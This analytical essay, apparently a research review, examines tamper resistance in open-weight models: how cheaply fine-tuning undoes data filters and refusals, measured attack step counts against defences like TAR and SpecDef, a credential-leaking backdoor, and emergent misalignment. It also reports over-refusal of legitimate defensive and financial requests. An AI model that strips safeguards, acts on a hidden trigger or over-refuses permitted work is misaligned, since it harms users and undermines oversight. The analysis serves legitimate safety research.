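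Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the filter had removed. The largest model matched the unfiltered model at filling in viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. At the same rates, recovering its average mutation score cost roughly $16 to $23. By a standard estimate, training that model from scratch takes more than 200 times as much computing as the most expensive recovery.

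Restoring the viral knowledge through fine-tuning makes the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter models, the loss on those proteins rose by at most 0.026, while fine-tuning closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins.

It seems to be a mistake for a vaccine group to skip this stage and fine-tune the filtered model directly on its own measurements. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models on the same mixture of viral and non-viral measurements, the filtered model finished 0.063 behind the unfiltered one on viral proteins. A model whose viral knowledge they had restored first finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one.

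For a text model, the group would need papers instead of sequences. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 papers, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. They treat this as enough to undo the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant after that much fine-tuning, so $50 may not restore everything that was lost. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would cost around ten times as much. Finding, cleaning and checking the papers would probably cost a laboratory more than the computing. The group also can't look up what is missing, because O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed.

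There are no comparable measurements for toxicology. Organophosphate pesticides and nerve agents act on the same enzyme, so a filter for chemical weapons could easily remove papers that a poison centre needs. The centre would then have to collect material on mechanisms, doses and antidotes. If the filter was as aggressive as some that Chen and colleagues tried, the centre might also have to restore some ordinary chemistry.

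Defensive security may be the hardest case. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The study measured refusals rather than missing knowledge, but a keyword filter on training data would probably make similar mistakes and remove material that defenders need.

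To fill the gap, a security team would need examples of real weaknesses and the exploits that use them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that data on complex real attacks is hard to get, partly because releasing it can raise ethical issues. Teams can make some of this data themselves. *CyberForge* (2026) describes inserting weaknesses into 80 software projects. The researchers kept a case only if the altered program still passed its own tests and an exploit worked on it but not on the original. This left 1,034 cases.

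Training student models on a teacher model's attempts at these cases raised the students' scores on a security benchmark by 3.3 to 14.7 points, but the experiment did not test whether such training would make up for filtering. The method also needs a teacher that is already good at security, which could be hard to find if most developers filtered their models.

### An attacker can do the same

If a vaccine group can restore its protein model for $80, an attacker can too. The protein study makes this look worse, because some of the most sensitive knowledge was the cheapest to restore. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance cost about $4 to $6 for listed pathogens and $2 or less for influenza A, compared with about $14 to $15 for a set of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

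Making the knowledge harder to relearn does not solve the problem, because it becomes harder for legitimate researchers as well as attackers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered data while also repeatedly pushing it away from medical text. Catching up with an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. The study used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so a medical laboratory would face this same extra training. Twenty times $50 is $1,000, which either side could probably pay, though finding enough good text might be harder.

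*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that removing every harmful document from the training data ensures that the model has learned nothing from them, but does not determine how quickly it could learn their contents later. A developer has to measure that speed separately.

The usual reply is that the laboratory and the attacker differ in the data, skills and trust they have. The data argument is fairly good for text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. A virology group already has experts who can choose the right papers, and most attackers don't. But this advantage shrinks once someone has assembled the data, and researchers can now apply for access to the WMDP biology papers.

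The data argument is weak for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could become stronger for data that nobody has collected yet. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposed framework for governing pathogen data, motivated by datasets that link viral genetics to traits such as transmissibility. The protein study gives that idea some support, because the models did not readily generalize from the remaining virus families to a missing one.

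Differences in skill offer less protection than they used to. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, filtering slows or deters attackers more than it blocks them, and language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), however, argues that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find this quite expensive. Even if that is true, a university laboratory's budget may be closer to the adversary's than to the developer's.

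The last difference, trust, is the only one of the three that does not depend on the attacker being poor or incompetent. A developer can check who works at a vaccine institute and give it a fuller model, for instance by using the removable knowledge modules described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. But this protects an open-weight model only if the institute keeps its copy private.

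The dilemma covers only knowledge that is useful for both research and harm. If the classifier's 50% threshold is a rough guide, such knowledge is a small part of what the strong filter removed. A developer could safely restore documents that a filter removes by mistake, such as the Crohn's disease review, or publish a collection of them for fine-tuners, because an attacker gains nothing from them.

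### Can dangerous ability be separated from general ability?

Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models called Inkling, aims to research whether developers can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge while leaving general intelligence intact. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026), a post by the company, describes this as an open research question. The post cites evidence from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filter but presents no new experiment on the question.

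Thinking Machines gives two reasons why separation might fail, with opposite effects on researchers. First, a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. The filter would then offer little protection, but the virology group would not lose much either. Second, dangerous knowledge may not be clearly distinct from ordinary technical knowledge. A developer could then get strong protection only by removing a good deal of ordinary science. Anthropic raises a similar worry about both filtering and its own removable modules.

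The existing experiments provide little evidence about the first possibility. In the protein study, filtering had more effect on larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models could fill the gap themselves. But protein models don't reason about virology, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* were deliberately limited, with training stopped once the unfiltered version answered about half of the WMDP questions correctly. A model that can prove new theorems might reconstruct much more of the missing knowledge from a general biology textbook.

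The evidence for the second is better. Harmless and hazardous biology overlap enough that O'Brien and colleagues had to leave virology out of their test of harmless knowledge, and the protein filter did the most damage to research on viruses that no control list covers. Separating weapons knowledge from law or history looks achievable with current methods, but separating it from vaccine research may require developers to decide virus by virus, and perhaps paper by paper, what to leave out.

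## Do legitimate fine-tuners gain anything from stronger safeguards?

A safeguard that survives training can also help people who never meant to remove it. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a chat model refuse fewer dangerous requests, so a business can ship a product that is less safe than the model it downloaded, and may not notice.

Qi and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against its tendency to refuse.

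### How often harmless training weakens refusals

A later paper, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how common the problem is in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained 120 of these with LoRA, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds for each model. The other 18 came from full fine-tuning of two models on three of the datasets. Every run lasted only 200 steps. The researchers then gave each model 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the answers provided real help.

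In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that got real help rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally helped with 0.7% of them. It helped with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instructions or coding exercises, and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same data. When asked how to rob a bank, the original model and a version trained on school mathematics refused, but a version trained on Alpaca started planning the robbery.

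A version of Ministral-8B trained on coding exercises had the highest rate, helping with 91.7% of the harmful requests, but the original Ministral already helped with 24.3%. Fine-tuning raised Llama's rate more, from 0.7% to as much as 84.4%.

How often fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. In the main LoRA experiment, which covered seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in every run, while Dolly (another set of general instructions) did so in 18 of 21 runs and the coding exercises in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and school mathematics did so in only 3 runs, all on the same model. The legal department's contract labels look more like exam questions than general instructions, so its model might keep most of its refusals. A company training a general customer-service assistant probably faces a greater risk of losing them.

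The results also varied by chance. Three runs that trained Qwen3-14B on the same coding exercises, differing only in random seed, produced models that helped with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. A company that tests one model and then retrains on the same data next month therefore can't assume that the new model is equally safe. Even very short runs can weaken refusals. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the share of harmful requests the model helped with had typically risen by 9 points after 25 steps, out of an eventual 22.

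### The model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones

A fine-tuned model could refuse less often because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it does but answers anyway. To find out which, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

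At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including those that helped with most harmful requests. But slightly later, just before the model begins its answer, the probes typically missed 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

This counts against forgetting as the main explanation. The fine-tuned models still encode that a request is harmful, but this information leads to a refusal less often. However, a probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. The near-perfect separation also depended partly on the choice of test requests. With requests from other collections, the probes did worse even on the original models, and fine-tuning weakened the separation somewhat.

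The result is fairly encouraging for fine-tuners, because repairing the link between recognizing danger and refusing may be easier than teaching a model again what is dangerous. The researchers leave open whether the surviving information about danger can be used to restore refusals.

### Some weak defences still prevent accidents

Some methods that fail against attackers may still be useful when there is no adversary, a case SpecDef's developers call the safety regime. The clearest example in TamperBench is CRL, which preserved general ability but did not reduce average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, however, Hossain and colleagues measured average harmfulness of 0.26 for CRL and 0.35 for the undefended model, a reduction of about a quarter. Both figures are probably higher than a typical fine-tuner would see, because TamperBench searches for the training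 settings that do the most damage.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, got a larger effect on one model by deleting a tiny fraction of its weights. They were studying how models produce harmful answers, and describe their results as insight rather than a defence ready for use. Their method gives every weight W a score:

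I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on harmful answers collected from a version of the model with its refusals removed. A strongly negative score means setting the weight to zero should make those answers less likely. The method leaves alone the weights that matter most for harmless text and sets the remaining weights with strongly negative scores to zero. These are roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

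The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on Dolly and scored their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The "before" figures below come from another of the paper's experiments, which used the same kind of English requests but no fine-tuning.

| Model | Unpruned: before → after Dolly | Pruned: before → after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
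| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated the problem in Llama but did much less for the larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-32B still ended up safer with pruning than without it, but only because it started from a lower score. Fine-tuning raised the score by about the same amount with pruning (0.140) as without it (0.129), so pruning doesn't seem to have made that model any more resistant to accidental damage.

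Pruning also made the models worse in a way that general benchmarks mostly did not detect. When Orgad and colleagues asked harmless questions about personal finance, the pruned Llama refused 70.1% of them, up from 2.3%. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but they began 46% to 73% of their answers with an apology. The pruned Llama would be useless to a bank for customer service as it stands. Training it on the bank's own data might fix this but might also bring back some of the harmful answers.

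Pruning is a weak defence against attackers. Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers, although some were vaguer and less useful than those from unpruned models.

The same paper also covers another kind of accident, emergent misalignment, in which models trained on bad advice in one area can start giving bad answers in others. One model trained on bad medical advice suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband should steal from him. A company could cause this by training on old support logs without checking the advice in them. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning a different set of weights before training, chosen using such data, reduced this spread. The pruned models learned the narrow task just as well as unpruned ones. But pruning the weights for harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, so companies can't rely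 on a safeguard against one accident to prevent the other.

Other safeguards, such as circuit breaking, do not survive harmless training. A developer who wants a safeguard to survive it therefore has to test this by fine-tuning the model on ordinary datasets such as Dolly.

### What companies are now advised to check

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced it for Microsoft as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), it covers 30 types of risk under five headings, from cybersecurity to bias.

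Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks. A company that checks only whether its new model answers customers correctly would see the improvement it wanted and could easily miss the weakened protections.

They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its downloaded file is the one the developer published, and record a missing signature as an open risk. This is sensible because someone else may have modified the model before the company downloaded it. Markovic describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the trigger appeared inside a coding tool, the model exposed the project's credentials. A safeguard that preserves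 refusals might not stop this, since the training data for such a backdoor need not look like a dangerous request.

A signature also can't detect damage from a company's own fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces new weights, and the original developer's signature gives no information about how they behave, so the company has to test refusals again after every training run. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达推出Model Risk Bench，联合微软构建AI模型风险评估体系* that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating model risks and possible remedies, on 1 December.

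Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out that running an open-weight model in-house protects sensitive data but makes the company responsible for monitoring usage and guarding against inappropriate content. Large companies may have staff for this. A small business that fine-tunes a model with a ready-made script probably doesn't, and may not know that fine-tuning can weaken its refusals.

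### Cheaper remedies

A fine-tuner who knows about the problem can deal with it in several ways without a hardened base model. The simplest is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that the model is still trained to refuse while it learns the new task. Adding 80 of these examples to a set of 1,600 would lengthen training by only 5%. The data should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

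Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives some idea of what safety training can achieve. Scale AI, which sells training data, trained an NVIDIA model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. The model's score on a test of 500 dangerous requests fell from 25.8 to 20.8 (lower is better), and it refused no more harmless requests than before. Further training lowered that score to 15.3 but raised the over-refusal score from 8.0% to 12.5%. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions did not drop.

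Scale AI trained another NVIDIA model to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. It then declined 59% of these requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training run cost about $186 in computing. NVIDIA reports that its own safety training improved content safety by 6% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Both companies have an interest in good results, and they trained general models rather than repairing a customer's fine-tuned one. Still, a few hundred dollars is a small expense compared with the 12.6 points of general ability that TAR's biosecurity version lost.

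A business running its own chatbot can also use filters, since it has no reason to leave them out. A probe could serve as a filter, and one trained on the original model often still works after fine-tuning. Probes can also compare fine-tuned versions of a model without generating any answers. The harmfulness signal just before the answer was weaker in versions that had lost more of their refusals, so a team could use it to choose which versions to test fully.

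Training choices help too. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning on the same models and data, and a team that trains with several seeds can keep the safest result. None of the experiments here compares a hardened model with an ordinary one whose owner took these precautions, so it is hard to say how much a built-in safeguard would add for a careful fine-tuner. I guess it would add little, even setting aside the drawback Scale AI reported.

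A built-in safeguard more clearly benefits everyone else, because it works even for people who don't know they need it, including the small business with its ready-made script and anyone who later builds on the business's model.

### Who wants refusals kept, and who needs them gone

Refusals matter most when the public can use the model. A health service, school or shop with a public chatbot wants its fine-tuned model to keep refusing harmful requests, both to protect users and to avoid embarrassment. The legal department gains much less, because its model reads contracts on the department's own machines and the staff are unlikely to ask it for anything harmful.

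Some professional users need a model that refuses selectively. Scale AI gives the example of a defence analyst on a closed network who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident. The model should provide the summary but refuse a request for ways to cause such an accident, even if it is presented as a training exercise. Stronger refusals would help this analyst only if the model still answered legitimate requests like the first.

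Others need to remove the model's refusals. Red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, want a model that will write the attack, and investigators of break-ins need one that will process attack code. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* describes a team that ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse about 17,000 attack events, because other models refused to process the exploit code. Safety researchers often need unrestricted models too. Orgad and colleagues had to remove their models' refusals before they could study how the models produce harmful answers.

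For these users, a defence that prevents accidental loss of refusals but not deliberate removal is close to ideal. If a shop fine-tunes a CRL model on customer questions, the model should keep more of its refusals, but a red-teamer or an attacker can still remove them with a short training run.

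## Does aiming at less skilled attackers cost less?

CRL barely reduces a model's general ability, but it does not stop anyone who sets out to remove the model's refusals. TAR resists somewhat better and reduces general ability far more. It is unclear whether other safeguards follow this pattern, which would let a developer who only wants to stop novices do so with little loss to harmless users. Almost nobody has measured how that loss changes with the skill of the attackers a safeguard is meant to stop. Outside researchers also often find that safeguards withstand less hostile training than their developers report, which makes it hard to establish what harmless users lose at a given level of resistance.

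### Claimed and tested resistance

Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps. Some of this gap may arise because one figure is in examples and the other is in steps. A step usually processes a batch of examples. TAR's simulated attacks used batches of 64, so 10,000 examples could take as few as 156 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

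Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, first wrote in their abstract that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but later changed this to hundreds. They assume an attacker who trains for about 500 steps, although in one of their tests the attacker made little progress in 1,000 steps.

When Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defences, they overcame TAR much sooner. They retrained each model at five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology knowledge.

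| Model | Score before retraining | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 10–30 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not within 510 | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not within 510 | 30–40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not within 510 | 66–126 |

TAR appears to work very well at the lowest learning rate, where the model finished at 30.7%, barely above where it started. Someone who ran a single script with cautious settings might give up. At the other four rates, TAR lasted three to seven times as long as the undefended model, but no more than 126 steps.

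The 60% mark is higher than the undefended model's starting score, so the retraining must have done more than restore what the safeguards had hidden. Attackers may not usually have training data that effective.

Rosati and colleagues also retrained a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had reported that it resisted retraining for 10,000 steps. The model stayed below 60% for 510 steps at one learning rate but passed 60% after about 126 steps at a higher rate. The two groups evidently scored the model differently, because its starting score was 40.8% in this test and 35.4% in the developers' multiple-choice test. The results don't directly contradict each other, but 10,000 steps is not a safe figure to plan around until independent researchers have reproduced it.

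### TamperBench's weaker attack

Some evidence suggests that stronger protection degrades a model more. Casper and colleagues note that when a defence survives repeated rounds of fine-tuning, the model tends to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. But this compares different methods, and a poorly designed method can degrade a model whether its protection is strong or weak.

TamperBench provides the most direct test of a lower target. Because several defences were meant for weaker attackers than the ones in their main benchmark, Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On each of three models, they first searched for the most damaging version of this attack, then for the settings of Booster and TAR-V (a simplified version of TAR) that best withstood it. Finally, they searched again for attacks on the defended models, so that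 a defence could not pass merely by fitting one attack.

Tuning helped a lot in some cases. On TamperBench's scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B. For TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The tuned versions also usually lost less general ability. However, every version, tuned or not, failed against the full-strength attack, with harmfulness of at least 0.82.

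The model lost less ability because Booster was tuned more carefully, not because it was aimed at a weaker attacker. Nobody had aimed the original settings at a stronger attacker, so the comparison is between careless and careful versions of a defence against the same weak attack. To find out whether a lower target preserves more ability, the researchers would have had to tune Booster against the strong attack as well and compare the two models' abilities. Even that might not have worked, because if a defence fails against the strong attack at every setting, there is no working version to compare.

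The savings in general ability are also fairly small for a test with 560 questions. A six-point difference, as with Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is not much larger than chance could produce, although five of the six cases went the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect.

Another problem with treating the weak attack as a test against novices is that most of its data is harmless. If each step used 16 examples, its 64 steps would cover about 1,000, of which only about 20 would be harmful. Hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones makes sense when an attacker uses a company's fine-tuning service, because the company may be checking the data. An attacker who has the weights has no reason to do this, and leaving out the harmless data takes no skill. The weak attack looks more like an accident, such as a shop training a model on support logs that contain a few harmful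 answers.

### What would stop a novice?

A novice with a ready-made script runs one attack, perhaps once, and does not know what to change if it fails. TamperBench does not score this kind of attacker, since its main results come from 40 attempts at each attack. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model's average over different malicious attacks roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would need to do. When they applied TAR themselves, that average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on the other two models. But they had already tuned each attack in the average, as a practitioner rather than a novice would.

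The averages in the TAR paper are closer to the novice's case, because Tamirisa and colleagues ran a fixed list of attacks. After an average attack, the biosecurity model answered only about half as many hazardous questions correctly as the undefended model, so a novice who picked one attack from the list would usually have been disappointed. However, the list was not a random sample of what novices use. TAR did worse against some ordinary, inexpensive kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated, and an unskilled attacker might choose one of those.

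So one of the safeguards that reduces general ability the most on record mainly stops people who don't adjust their settings. SpecDef stops practitioners who use standard tools and barely reduces the model's general ability. But it probably ruins harmless fine-tuning, and the limit theorem shows how a funded team can get around it.

| Target tier | Resistance needed | Resistance shown | Measured cost to harmless users |
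|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A ready-made attack, run without adjustment | TAR: 35.2% on hazardous questions after an average attack, against 70.5% undefended | 12.6 points of MMLU |
| Practitioner | More than thousands of steps, at any learning rate | SpecDef: ordinary retraining failed at every learning rate tested | At most 1 point on standard benchmarks; effect on useful fine-tuning not measured |
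| Funded team | Attacks designed for the particular safeguard | DLR-Lock, by its developers' account | |

All three entries for resistance come from the safeguards' developers. The drawbacks for legitimate users do not increase steadily from one tier to the next, and they differ in kind. An economist who never fine-tunes would much prefer SpecDef to TAR. The legal department might choose TAR, because a slightly worse model that can learn contracts is more useful to it than a good one that cannot.

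### Turning one method up and down

TAR and SpecDef differ in method as well as in the attackers they target, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the target. A cleaner experiment would build versions of one safeguard for progressively stronger attackers and measure what harmless users lose with each version. No published study seems to have done this.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran parts of the experiment needed to answer this. Reducing the weight on tamper resistance preserved 7.8 points of general ability, but they tested both versions against the same attacks. The test therefore showed that the lower-weight version was a weaker defence against those attacks, but not whether it would be adequate against less skilled attackers. They also varied the length of the simulated attacks and, in another experiment, left out one kind of simulated attack, which raised the average hazardous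 score from 35.2% to 44.9%. They did not report how general ability changed in either experiment, so the results don't show how much ability is lost by aiming for a more ambitious target.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, come closer. Their method, UNDO, starts with a model that has unlearned something in the usual shallow way, so that a little retraining would bring it back. It damages all of the model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the undamaged version's outputs. With θ for the weights before the damage and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

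(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

If α is 0, the weights don't change, and as α approaches 1, the old weights disappear. The other setting, β, controls the amount of noise and matters less. Heavier damage destroys more of the knowledge that unlearning only hid. The repair then restores the abilities that the unlearned model still displays, but not the hidden ones.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a very small model that had learned both English and Korean. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, each time continuing the repair until the model had regained at least 95% of its earlier English performance or had gone through all the training data once. They then retrained the model on Korean for 500 steps and compared it with a model that had only been through unlearning and one trained from scratch without any Korean.

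Resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing used for the repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as the model that had never seen Korean, and it used 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train that model. In another experiment, which removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, resistance improved meaningfully only once α reached 0.55. A developer who wants only modest protection might therefore not be able to get it from a weak setting.

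These results are good evidence that a lower target can save the developer computing time. Shortening TAR's simulated attacks from 64 steps to 8 would likewise cut the total number of attack steps from 48,000 to 6,000. We can infer much less about the effect on harmless users, because Lee and colleagues deliberately repaired every version to about the same level and did not test how well the repaired models learned new harmless tasks.

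They also tried using UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The treated model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. They attribute this drop to a very short repair phase, which used data equivalent to 0.015% of the original training set. They used only one value of α for the main comparison, so the results do not show how the loss would change for a stronger or weaker attacker.

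### One shared copy can be enough

A serious objection to aiming only at less skilled attackers is that they can download a copy of the model that someone more skilled has unlocked. A safeguard that some practitioners can remove may therefore fail to stop novices too.

People already share such copies in large numbers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese that found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware and so are easier to use without specialist equipment. The rest held merged models and malicious datasets. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that included or recommended an uncensored model, or used one by default. Someone who installs an application that uses one by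 default gets an uncensored model without having to look for it.

An earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads, for a total of roughly 179 million. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy.

The download figure is a poor measure of how many people want to use a model for harm. The ten most popular models had at least 2.5 million downloads each, so the average is much higher than a typical model's count. The tenth, StarChat-β, is a coding assistant, and many of its users may not have cared whether it refused anything. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated tests inflate download counts, while a company can serve many users from a single download. The two counts of models also used different search methods,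 so the slightly higher 2026 count does not measure growth.

Nearly all of these copies presumably come from models with ordinary safeguards, which are easy to remove. Better safeguards would reduce the number of people able to make a copy, but once any of them shares one, nobody can reliably recall it.

### What a low target could still achieve

The most common reply is that delay is useful. For example, if a new model is good at finding software flaws, an extra month before an uncensored copy appears would give maintainers time to find and fix some of those flaws with the original.

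Delaying an attacker by a month would be worthwhile, but the resistance measured so far falls far short of that. At ten seconds a step, 126 steps take 21 minutes, and 40 attempts of that length take 14 hours. A month's delay from step count alone would require about 260,000 steps. A useful delay is more likely to come from other obstacles, such as needing a much larger computer, data that is hard to find, or knowledge of how the safeguard works.

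A better argument is that novices face obstacles even after someone else has removed the safeguard. They have to find a copy, choose one that fits their hardware and trust a stranger not to have hidden a backdoor in it. The copy may also be worse than the original if removing the safeguard damaged the model. Some people with only a passing interest in causing harm will give up at one of these points. Compressed copies and ready-made applications make giving up less likely for popular models, but a model with few users may never attract anyone who wants to remove its safeguard.

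I don't think the case for tamper resistance gains much from the fact that most users never look for an uncensored copy. Ordinary refusals stop people who use the official model unmodified as well as a tamper-resistant version would. Stronger safeguards make a difference for novices who would run a script to remove refusals but wouldn't download a model with the refusals already removed. Downloading is easier than running the script, so this group is probably small once a good uncensored copy exists. Before then, it could include most novices who want one.

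The objection also depends on who is willing to share. A funded team that unlocks a model for weapons work has good reasons to keep it secret, and a government might classify it. Hobbyists who dislike refusals have reason to publish, because other people will thank them and use their models. To keep novices out, a developer therefore has to stop the most skilled person who would publish an unlocked copy. That person may be much less skilled than the most dangerous attacker. It thus makes more sense to design safeguards against practitioners than against novices, even if the developer is worried about novices.

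How likely someone is to share also depends on what the safeguard removed. Many people want a model that refuses less, often for harmless reasons such as writing fiction or studying malware, so somebody will almost certainly try to produce one. Fewer people want to restore missing virology knowledge, and they need suitable data to do it, so it could take longer for a restored copy to become public. The person who publishes it may not be an attacker. For example, a vaccine group that spends $79 restoring a protein model might upload it so that colleagues don't have to repeat the work.

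## Do legitimate users leave for unprotected models?

Legitimate fine-tuners who dislike a hardened model can stop using it, which avoids most of the damage but loses them whatever protection the safeguard gave. As far as developers have disclosed, no leading open-weight model ships with strong hardening like TAR's, so nobody has yet seen how users react to one. The best evidence comes from how people move between models for other reasons and from disputes over filtered training data and strict refusals.

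### Three ways to leave

The most obvious way for users to leave a hardened model is to fine-tune another developer's model instead. People who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face usually tag it with its parent, so this switch should show up as fewer new derivatives of the hardened model and more of its rivals.

Users can also stay on a version released before the hardening, and their new derivatives would then carry that version's tag. People often keep building on older models anyway. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives during a year in which they had few new releases. However, a company's use can't be tracked if it saved its own copy and never downloads the model again.

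The third way is to use a stripped copy, which is the same model without its safeguard. Download statistics can make this look good for the developer, because the stripped copy counts as another derivative of the hardened model if the uploader tags that model as the parent. Lambert and Brand's count omits models that other people build on the stripped copy, because it includes only direct derivatives of the major models on their list.

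Some users might give up on open models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Half used both open and closed models, and 29% used only open ones, so nearly two-thirds of those using open models already had a closed one they could use instead. A closed model would not help the legal department, whose contracts must stay on its own premises.

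### A market that moves quickly

Fine-tuners have changed their favourite developer several times in the last few years, with no hardening involved. By Lambert and Brand's count, the French company Mistral was behind 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta reached 44% in August 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen had 69% by February 2026. The regional figures changed just as fast:

| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 |
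|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 70% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | about 26% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 4% |

A count from South Korea shows the same trend. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports figures from the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August, 49.3% were derived from Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. The share derived from American models fell from 79.5% to 35.9%. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but the South Korean press had already published the think tank's figures.

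In the report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models by August. Hugging Face also reported that Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta.

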